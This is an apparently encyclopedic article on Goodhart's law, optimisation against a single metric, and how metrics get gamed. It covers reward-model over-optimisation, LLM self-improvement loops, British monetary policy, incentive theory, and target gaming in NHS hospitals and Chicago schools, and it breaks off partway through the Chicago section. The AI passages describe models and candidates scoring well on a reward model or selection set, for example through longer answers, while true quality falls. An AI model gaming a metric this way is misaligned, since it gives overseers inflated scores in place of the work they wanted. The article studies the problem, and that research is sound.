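# Adjusting a system against one evaluation metric, and how the metric is gamed

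## A goal, a metric and rounds of adjustment

People improve many systems by making a change, checking one number, keeping the change if the number rose, and then trying another. School districts adjust their teaching this way using test scores, websites adjust their pages using clicks, and AI developers adjust their models using scores on standard tests. The routine takes little effort, and it works even when nobody can explain why a change helped. But the number only stands in for what people want, so repeated adjustment can raise the number while what they want stays the same or gets worse. Social scientists and economists described this problem in the 1970s. It is usually called Goodhart's law, the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

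### The loop

Take a web search engine. Its owners want people to find what they are looking for. That is the *goal*: what the people running a system want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody can read satisfaction off a server log, so the owners pick a *metric*, a single number that takes the goal's place when they adjust the system. The work then runs like this:

1. Choose the metric, for instance the number of searches per user.
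2. Change the system. Engineers might show a new ranking formula to a random share of visitors and leave the rest on the old one.
3. Read the metric for both groups.
4. Keep the change if the metric rose, and drop it if not.
5. Go back to step 2, starting from whichever version survived.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one *round*. Web companies call the comparison inside it an A/B test, and they know that a lot depends on step 1. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) lists two requirements for a metric. It must be sensitive enough to detect a real difference, and a rise in it must mean a better experience for users.

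Searches per user can rise when a search engine gets worse. During a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing, a bug made the results much worse, and the number of searches per user went up because people needed more attempts to find anything. Bing's executives had made the company's share of all searches one of their long-term criteria, so more searches looked like success, and a team that followed the five steps exactly would have kept the bug. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), which retells the episode, points out that poor results would in time send those users to another search engine.

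AI agents now run the same loop without a person in each round. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported on an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, who used a coding agent to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. The metric was a useful guide here, because the gains carried over to a model that had not been used to choose the changes. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes three parts of the set-up: an evaluation file that stays frozen, a training file that the agent may edit, and plain-language instructions to keep only improvements. The same paper notes that people who have since scaled up the loop name Goodhart's law as its central vulnerability.

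*Optimisation pressure* is how hard people select or train a system to raise a metric. Seven hundred experiments in two days put far more of this pressure on the metric than a dozen A/B tests a year.

The metric often matters to people outside the team too. A *governed party* is a person, organisation or AI model that the system scores, ranks, rewards or restricts. For a search engine, this includes every website owner. A site owner can make a *real improvement* by writing a clearer page, or can stuff the page with popular search words. The second is *gaming*, which means moving the metric by means that do not serve the goal. A metric can also mislead without gaming, as it did at Bing.

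In AI, the metric is often itself a model. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or accurate takes a person some care, and training requires far more judgements than people can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict them. Its predicted score serves as the metric when they train the chatbot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies over-optimisation in reward models that predict which of two answers a person will prefer. *Over-optimisation* means pushing the metric past the point where the goal starts to get worse.

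### Four ways for a metric and a goal to part

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four types. In the paper's model, a regulator, meaning whoever runs the system, cannot act on the goal directly and so allows only states of the world in which the metric reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

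The mildest failure, called regressional, is selection on noise, and it affects every inexact metric. The metric equals the goal plus random error, so a candidate with a very high score is probably good and probably also had good luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate may not be the best player.

A relationship that holds over the ordinary range can fail at extremes, and selecting for high scores pushes a system towards them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so its readings stop tracking storm damage. Gao and colleagues describe the equivalent for reward models. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model will keep rewarding length even after extra words stop helping. They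 had seen models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between noise and extreme cases to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extreme cases as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

The causal link between a metric and a goal breaks only when someone intervenes in the world, whereas noise and extreme cases can cause problems through selection alone. For example, a planner who measures wind speeds and builds many windmills where the wind is strong will slow the wind, even if the original measurements were perfect. Similarly, if a teacher drills pupils in test-taking skills that raise their scores on two different tests, the score on one test becomes a worse predictor of the score on the other. In the crudest case, a teacher with control over the grades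 changes them.

In the adversarial case, another party with its own aims responds to the metric. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant flag as only supposedly historical, British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes. Even without a reward, a party that knows which number the regulator will select on can arrange for high scores to coincide with what it wants.

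These failures often occur together, but they are worth distinguishing because they produce different curves of the goal against the metric. Gao and colleagues proved that if the error is normally distributed and independent of the goal, the expected goal always rises with the metric. So when the goal falls as the metric rises, this kind of error cannot be the whole explanation.

### Picking the best of many

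Suppose each candidate has a quality G, and the metric is G plus noise, where quality and noise are independent and both standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The candidates could be job applicants, versions of a web page, or answers from a chatbot. Chatbot developers often draw n answers to one question and keep the answer that a reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-n sampling.

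*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the largest of ten standard normal draws at 1.54 on average, and the largest of 1,000 at about 3.24. The metric here is the sum of two such draws, one for quality and one for noise, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. The winning score therefore averages 2.18 for the best of 10 and 4.58 for the best of 1,000. The average quality behind a score is the score times the share of the metric's variance that comes from quality, Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)). That share is one half here, so the winners' quality averages 1.09 and 2.29.

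The gap between score and quality has more than doubled, from 1.09 to 2.29. The harder people search, the more wrong they will be if they treat the score as a measure of quality. Picking the top scorer is still the right decision, because quality has also more than doubled.

This reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error with other kinds of error. If enormous errors are frequent enough (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The candidate with the highest score is then likely to be one with an enormous error.

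With ordinary noise, developers can learn the winner's true quality by measuring it again. The second reading has fresh noise that played no part in the selection, so it averages 1.09 or 2.29, the correct values. This is why developers keep a *held-out test set*, which is data they use only to score a model and never to train it. Held-out data matters as much for choosing between versions as for training one.

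Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested what happens without that precaution over many rounds. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates per round, and kept the best candidate if it beat the current version on a small, fixed selection set of tasks. They measured the true effect on a separate set of 600 items. In exploratory runs, once a first rewrite had improved the one-sentence starting instruction, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites were better than the version they would replace. In a larger pre-registered study, the final score overstated held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

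More selection data made the score less inflated but did not reliably make the product better. Held-out gains grew with the selection set on a question-classification task but not on school mathematics problems. The errors also did not simply add up from round to round. A version that won partly by luck is harder to beat on the same items, which may explain why changes accepted in later rounds overstated their gains by less than would be predicted with fresh items (5.2 points against 9.7, with 16 items). Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

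Now suppose one candidate in ten games the metric, adding 3 points to its score with no change in its quality. Among 1,000 candidates, about 100 do this. The best of those 100 would score 3.55 without gaming, so the top one scores about 6.55, while the best of the 900 others scores about 4.5. The winner is almost always a candidate that gamed the metric, and its quality averages half of 3.55, or 1.77.

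| Selection | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10, no gaming | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Best of 1,000, no gaming | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Best of 1,000, one in ten gaming | 6.55 | 1.77 | 4.77 |

Gaming has raised the winning score by two points and lowered quality by half a point. Without gaming, a search through 100 candidates would have found the same quality, so the effort spent on the other 900 was wasted. Measuring the winner again no longer shows how good it is, so someone would have to examine quality by other means. If the trick works as well on the new data as on the old, a second measurement removes the luck but keeps the 3 points from the trick, and averages 4.77.

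Searching through more candidates would still raise quality, though from a lower base, because every candidate that games the metric gets the same 3-point bonus. Quality would fall as pressure rises only if something else also went wrong, for example if the candidates that neglected quality most got the biggest bonuses.

### How much pressure

A common measure of how far optimisation has gone in AI models is the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*, which measures how far a trained model's outputs have moved from those of its starting point. It is calculated by dividing each output's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, then averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs the new model produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has changed. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that if a selector accepts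 only outputs from some subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's original probability. Always choosing at random from the top tenth therefore gives a divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats.

Picking the best of n is a slightly softer kind of selection, because the best of ten falls outside the top tenth about a third of the time. Its divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 1.40 nats for the best of 10 and 5.91 nats for the best of 1,000. The growth is slow. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, by OpenAI's reckoning.

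Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. It is close to the true value when the n samples are unlikely to include the same output twice. If a model has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. In the worked example, scores vary continuously and never tie, so the formula holds exactly.

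Adding the gamers to the pool doesn't change the divergence. The best of 1,000 is 5.91 nats from the starting point whether quality averages 2.29 or 1.77, because the divergence measures how far the selection has moved, not whether it moved closer to the goal. Divergence is also a poor basis for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself step by step, reaches a far larger divergence than best-of-n sampling before either the gains or the damage appear.

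The worked example had an answer because it fixed the distribution of quality, the noise and the gamers' bonus in advance. People who run real systems know none of these, so they have to learn from experience whether the goal keeps improving over successive rounds and what changes when the governed parties respond.

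## Campbell, Goodhart and the economics of rewarding one measure, 1969–1991

In the 1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, and Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, each drew a general warning from what they had seen happen to official numbers. Campbell's law and Goodhart's law originally addressed different problems, though writers now often treat them as one idea. Campbell was writing about people who tamper with a number because it is used to make decisions, and Goodhart about a forecasting equation that had stopped working.

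### Campbell's two laws

Versions of Campbell's law date from 1969, and the version usually quoted comes from a 1976 paper. Campbell stated two laws. The first is that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it. The second is that heavier use makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

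Campbell used police work to show that rewarding a measure can corrupt both the measure and the process it is meant to monitor. Some American authorities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, so the clearance rate affected how courts punished burglars. Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell relied on here, believed that many of these confessions were false.

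In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children with teaching machines, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. They taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. Campbell thought tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the score became the goal.

Campbell compared elections and the census in Chicago. Elections had elaborate safeguards against fraud and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had long tried to corrupt them. Hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

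Campbell called most of this evidence anecdotal and claimed the laws only for the United States, although he added a Soviet example in which factories made the largest nails when their target was set by weight and the smallest when it was set by number. He also named indicators that seemed fairly resistant to distortion, including the cost-of-living index. By his own account, governments already used that index in decisions, which counts against a strict reading of his law. Campbell wanted researchers to find out what protected such indicators. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator had caught the contractors. Better evidence on when targets corrupt came later, from hospitals and schools.

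### British money after 1971

Goodhart's problem was technical. A central bank cannot set inflation directly, so it looks for something it can steer that moves with inflation, such as the quantity of money. Narrow money, or M1, is roughly cash plus bank deposits that people can spend at once. Broad money, or M3, also includes deposits that earn interest. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls estimating with a colleague, Andrew Crockett, how much money people in Britain wanted to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. In their 1970 results, the relationship looked quite stable for both kinds of money.

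The Bank preferred M3 as its main guide, partly for reasons that had little to do with forecasting. Fforde, an adviser to the Bank's Governor, explained in his 1982 paper *Setting monetary objectives* that accountants could link M3 directly to government borrowing, bank lending and flows of money from abroad. This made M3 useful for coordinating policy inside government and explaining that policy to Parliament and the markets.

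The Bank then relied on the estimates. Governments had limited bank lending almost continuously since 1939. If the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could remove the limits and control money through interest rates alone. It did so in 1971 with a reform called Competition and Credit Control.

Banks were now free to compete, and they began bidding for large deposits. They issued certificates of deposit, which pay market rates of interest and can be sold on by the holder. Goodhart thinks the rates were at times so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a bank loan and depositing the money straight back. Such a loan adds to M3 without anyone spending more.

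In a 1974 Bank study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten. In eight of those quarters the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty. The M1 equation missed by that much only twice. New equations that included the interest rate on certificates of deposit explained the growth of M3 better.

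The failure that inspired Goodhart's law did not involve gaming. The banks wanted deposits and had no reason to care what M3 was. M3 was also not yet an official target in the usual sense, since by Fforde's account the government first published a target for it in the autumn of 1976. In the terms Manheim and Garrabrant later used, this was a causal failure, because the old relationship had depended on the lending controls, which the Bank removed because it trusted the relationship.

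Banks later learned to game the measure. Late in 1973 the Bank limited the growth of their interest-bearing deposits, under a scheme one official nicknamed the corset. Goodhart judges that it worked rather well the first time, and the growth of M3 slowed quickly. When the authorities brought the corset back later in the decade, banks were better prepared and arranged credit in forms that did not show up as deposits. The government abolished the corset in the summer of 1980. Goodhart and his colleagues expected the business returning to banks to add a little over 2% to M3 in a single month, but M3 rose by nearly 5%.

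This embarrassed Margaret Thatcher's government, which had made M3 the centrepiece of its financial strategy despite warnings from the Bank. M3 kept growing fast in the early 1980s, yet inflation fell at almost exactly the rate the government had wanted. By the spring of 1982 the official target range covered three measures of money instead of one.

Such equations performed badly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and Goodhart observed that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the measure the central bank had chosen. Hacche's figures fit this for Britain. But *A transactions demand for money*, a Bank of England article of 1978, describes a general view that the British equations had broken down however one defined money. The period also included an oil shock and a property boom, and critics of the Bank blamed loose policy. The British record clearly shows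 that a change of regime can break a relationship, but it is weaker evidence that choosing a measure causes the break.

### From a joke to a maxim

The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to a paper that Goodhart gave at its conference in Sydney in July 1975. The paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in Goodhart, 1984), called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person account, calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

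In that account, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's 1997 memoir puts this more bluntly, without "tend to", and refers to governments that rely on a regularity they have observed. In both versions, a relationship between two quantities collapses. In 1973 M3 was still a count of bank money, but the Bank could no longer learn from it what it wanted to know about incomes and prices.

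Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." This wording comes from the anthropologist Strathern's article about the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997). Strathern was restating Keith Hoskin, who had applied Goodhart's idea to accountability in general a year earlier.

Strathern's wording changed the claim. It leaves out the second quantity, so the fault seems to lie in the measure. It states a tendency as a certainty. It also moves the law from economic policy to the scoring of people, which was Campbell's subject, but omits his point that the trouble grows with use. Taken literally, the sentence is too strong. Someone who picks the highest scorer out of 1,000 candidates has made the score a target, and with ordinary noise the winner is still much better than the best of ten.

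In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave a theoretical explanation for Goodhart's worry, now known as the Lucas critique. Economic statistics record what people did under the policies of the time. When policy changes, people change their behaviour, so equations fitted to the old data cannot predict the result. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the problem with wedding rings. Sales of rings may predict births, but restricting their sale would not reduce births, because couples can marry without a ring. Steele considers Lucas less pessimistic than Goodhart, because Lucas offered a remedy, which is to model how people would respond to the new policy. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart says his own version is more general in one respect. Once officials have announced a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook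 manipulation by others.

### Paying for one task out of two

Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, described the problem for employers in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Kerr observed that universities hope professors will teach well but promote them for their research. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won. Those in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour, so they had more reason to avoid danger than to win. Kerr argued that these people were responding sensibly to their rewards, and that whoever set the rewards should examine them first. He did not work out how large a reward should be when the hoped-for behavior is hard to measure.

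In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) sought to explain why most employees received fixed wages, even in jobs with good measures of output, when standard economic theory recommended paying people for results. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and that paying for one affects how much attention a worker gives to the others. Their example was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

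In the model, a worker (the agent) divides effort between tasks. The employer sees only an imperfect measure of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus in proportion to that measure. The model's conclusions depend on how working on one task affects the difficulty of working on another.

Suppose a teacher puts effort x into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort y into reasoning, which nothing measures. The effort costs the teacher

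(x² + y²)/2 + xy/2.

Because of the last term, the more time the teacher spends on one task, the more tiring an extra hour on the other becomes. The teacher also gets a satisfaction of 1 from each unit of effort on either task. The school pays a bonus of b for each unit of x.

The teacher adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. For basic skills that means x + y/2 = 1 + b, and for reasoning it means y + x/2 = 1. Solving the two equations gives

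x = 2/3 + 4b/3 and y = 2/3 − 2b/3.

Each increase in the bonus therefore takes half as much effort from reasoning as it adds to basic skills. Whether this does harm depends on the goal. If pupils need both, so that basic skills are worth little to someone who cannot reason, the goal can be written simply as x times y. If more of one can make up for less of the other, the goal is x + y.

| Bonus b | Measured effort x | Unmeasured effort y | Goal if both are needed (x × y) | Goal if one can replace the other (x + y) |
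|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

If pupils need both basic skills and reasoning, a small bonus helps but a large one does harm. The goal, which in this case is the product of the two, peaks at a bonus of 0.25. At 0.5, measured effort has doubled but the goal is back where it started. At 1, the teacher has stopped teaching reasoning, so the goal is zero even though the metric is at its highest in the table. If basic skills can replace reasoning, the same teacher's response improves the goal with each increase in the bonus. The metric changes in the same way in both cases, so the school could not tell from the test scores which situation it was in.

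Effort on one task can also make the other easier. A teacher whose pupils read well, for example, may find it easier to teach them to argue. If the last term in the cost is −xy/2 instead of +xy/2, raising the bonus from 0 to 1 increases measured effort from 2 to 3.33 and unmeasured effort, which earns no bonus, from 2 to 2.67.

### When a fixed wage is best

The table leaves out the cost of the teacher's effort and any dislike of risky pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom include both, and find that when the second task cannot be measured at all, the best bonus is

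b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ is how much a little more effort on the measured task adds to the goal, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other. The worker's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure.

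The numerator is the value of extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy, because the worker then bears the risk of bad luck. In the teacher's case C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½, so without noise the formula becomes b = B₁ − B₂/2. If the teacher's satisfaction counts as a reduction in the cost of working, the best bonus is ½ when the goal is x + y and 1/7 when it is x times y. Both are smaller than 1, the value of an extra unit of measured effort when the goal is x + y.

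The top line can also be zero or negative, and then a school should not reward test scores even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest case for a fixed wage is a contractor renovating a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, and a job done without care is worthless. The contractor cares only about the total hours worked and will work a certain number without a bonus. Even the smallest bonus for speed then leads the contractor to spend every hour on speed. With a fixed price, the contractor has no reason to prefer one use of those hours over another and will follow the owner's wishes. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, so it does not depend on noise in the measure.

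The result depends on the contractor being willing to work without a bonus, because one who did nothing without it would give the owner no care under either arrangement. It also requires hours to be perfectly interchangeable between the tasks. The teacher's hours are less interchangeable, so a small bonus could still help there.

An employer who wants strong incentives can change the job instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, then paying a large bonus only in the first, so that the worker who can earn the bonus has no hard-to-measure task to neglect. Employers can also restrict what else people do at work, which makes the neglected task more attractive without paying for it.

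Some facts about American business fit the theory. When it was hard to measure what each salesperson had sold, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the managers of similar company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchise owner also owns the restaurant's long-term value, and so has a reason to protect it that a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would lack. The model can explain these patterns, but other differences between owners and employees might explain them too.

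### What makes a measure worth paying for

In work published in 1992 and cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom, the economist George Baker asked which measures deserve a strong reward. He showed that this depends on whether the worker's actions change the measure in the same way as they change the goal, rather than on how closely the measure has followed the goal in the past. A shop's sales and profits may rise and fall together for years because both depend on the state of the economy. But if the manager earns a bonus on sales, cutting prices will raise the bonus and may lower the profit.

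A simplified version of the model puts a number on this. Let a unit of effort on each possible action add f to the goal and g to the metric, with different values of f and g for different actions. The cost of each action is half the square of the effort, and the worker has no motive except the bonus. The worker will put effort bg into each action. Subtracting the cost from the gain and choosing the best b gives

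b = Σfg / Σg²,

where Σ means the sum over all the actions. The largest possible net gain, if the employer could direct every action, is Σf²/2. The share of it that the best bonus achieves is (Σfg)² / (Σf² × Σg²), which is 1 when the metric responds to every action in proportion to the goal, and 0 when the responses have nothing in common.

If two actions serve the goal equally and the metric counts only one of them, the share is one half. If the metric counts both equally but also counts a third action that does nothing for the goal, such as drilling pupils in test tricks, the share is two thirds. The best bonus then falls from 1 to 2/3, and the worker still spends a third of all effort on the tricks.

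## Hospital and school targets, 1990s–2010s

Economic models show how a rewarded number can draw effort away from a goal, but not how often this happens. Some of the best measurements come from England's National Health Service (NHS), which set strict limits on waiting times from 2000, and Chicago's public schools, which began using test scores to judge schools and pupils in 1996. In both, the authorities attached serious consequences to a headline number, and researchers could compare that number with records that staff had less power, or less reason, to influence.

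### Star ratings

From 2001 to 2005 every NHS trust in England (an organisation that ran hospitals, ambulances or other local services) received a yearly rating of zero to three stars. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score and gave priority to a few key targets. Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror". The government published the results, and managers whose trusts did badly risked losing their jobs.

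Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were coming. Ambulance trusts had been told since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. In 2002–03 the same target became a key one for their star ratings, which changed the consequences of missing it, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

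Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. When times are recorded accurately, the number of calls declines unevenly with each extra minute of response time. These trusts' figures instead had a spike at the eight-minute target, which strongly implied that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. Trusts also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%.

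Some hospitals also cancelled operations or brought in extra staff during the period when the government measured emergency waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. In the most serious case, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of unmeasured tasks.

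Patient surveys give a rough check on the emergency figures. Officially, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department in 2004–05, but only 77% of those surveyed said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, so the gap does not directly measure false recording. But the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

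Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much gaming took place. NHS trusts supplied much of the data used to rate them, and no one audited it systematically.

### England against Scotland

The limits on waits for planned hospital treatment allow a better test, because Scotland had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the English regime. English hospitals had until March 2001 to ensure that nobody was waiting more than 18 months. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* reports that the limit then fell in steps to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

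*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the change in English waits after 2000 with the change in Scottish waits over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Subtracting the Scottish change removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, as long as waits would otherwise have followed the same trend in each.

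English waits fell by 13 days on average relative to Scottish ones, and by 55 days at the 90th percentile, the wait that only a tenth of patients exceed. The regression coefficients imply that more than half of this difference came from waits getting longer in Scotland. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that English waits would also have lengthened without the targets. Propper and colleagues point out that trends were similar in Wales and Northern Ireland, which also lacked the English regime. Their earlier paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), found that comparisons with Scotland varied depending on whether published or unpublished data were used, but that England did better with either.

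Hospitals could suspend patients who were supposedly unready for surgery, and the official count ignored the time they spent suspended. Propper and colleagues measured waits from the decision to admit a patient until the admission, so a suspension could not shorten them. However, their data would not include patients whom a hospital removed from the list and never treated.

They then looked for the harm that critics had predicted. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals had not shortened the queue simply by treating fewer people. Emergency admissions and length of stay showed no effect. The share of patients dying within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7%. Among emergency heart-attack patients it fell by 2.1 points, from an average of 15.8%. Waiting times did not cluster just below the limit either, perhaps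 because the limit kept falling and patients just under one year's limit would soon exceed the next.

Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals and found some manipulation. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the waiting-time limit unless treated within three months. For each extra percentage point of pressure, a hospital admitted just under 1% more patients, but it also suspended about 2% more and removed nearly 3% more from the list. Higher pressure had no clear effect on deaths, but this evidence covers only treated patients, and Propper and colleagues accept that suspended or removed patients may have been worse off.

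### The four-hour limit and bunching

No such comparison was possible for emergency departments, because systematic records of waits began only in 2004, when the four-hour limit came into force across England. Hospitals at first had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours. The threshold fell to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95% threshold in any week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice its average income from an emergency patient.

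Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used a method called *bunching*, which estimates the effect of a threshold from the pile-up of cases beside it. They counted how many of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 ended in each ten-minute band, and found a large spike just before four hours. To estimate how long patients would have stayed without the four-hour limit, they fitted a smooth curve to the bands below 180 minutes and above 400, where they assumed the limit had no effect, and extended it across the gap. They set the upper boundary so that the surplus of patients before four hours matched the shortage after it. They estimated that the limit cut the average stay by 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those whose stays it shortened from over four hours to under four.

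A spike at a threshold shows that people are responding to it, but not how. In the ambulance trusts, it pointed to false records. In emergency departments, it could have meant false records, faster care or hurried decisions, so Gruber and colleagues looked for signs of each. Accurately recorded times in minutes should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and departures from that pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and paid the fines, which suggests that they couldn't easily alter the times.

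Effects on treatment were harder to isolate. Patients who would have stayed longer than four hours tended to be sicker, so hurrying them changed the mix of patients who left within four hours. Gruber and colleagues calculated how that change alone should have affected admissions and deaths, and treated any remaining difference as the effect of the limit. This assumes that hospitals did not pick unusual patients to hurry. To check, the researchers ran the same calculation on patients' ages, which hospitals cannot change, and correctly found no effect. The hurried patients did have slightly worse medical histories, but that would make any benefit look smaller.

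After adjustment for the mix of patients, the limit raised a patient's chance of admission to a ward by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital, so many of them seem to have been made to meet the limit. The total cost of care rose by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and the reduction after a year was about 3%. The published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), gives the same estimates of 21 minutes and 14%.

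Faster care seems to explain the lives saved better than the extra admissions do. The most dangerous diagnoses had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but no larger rise in admissions. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths still fell about as much as on quiet days. This part of the evidence is not causal, according to a VoxEU column on the study. The main estimates leave out any gains or losses from the new staff and computer systems that hospitals had introduced to meet the target.

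Some still defended the limit long afterwards. A commentary reported by Medical Xpress (2022) said it would remain the gold standard until someone devised a better measure that patients trusted, and blamed shortages of beds and staff for hospitals' failure to meet it.

### Changed answers in Chicago

From 1996, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test. A school that then failed to improve could lose its entire staff. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade.

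Teachers could raise these scores by altering the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for this in the answers that pupils gave to every question from 1993 to 2000, using two kinds of evidence. The first was a large gain in a class's scores followed by a poor result for the same pupils a year later, because a forged gain leaves no knowledge behind. They ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against similar classes and calculated

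(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)².

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores 1.71 out of a possible 2. If it falls only to the 60th percentile, as might happen after a year with an excellent teacher, it scores 1.06.

The second kind of evidence came from the pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt searched for blocks of identical answers that were unlikely to arise by chance, and for classes that missed easy questions but got hard ones right. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall, and whether that similarity was concentrated in a few questions.

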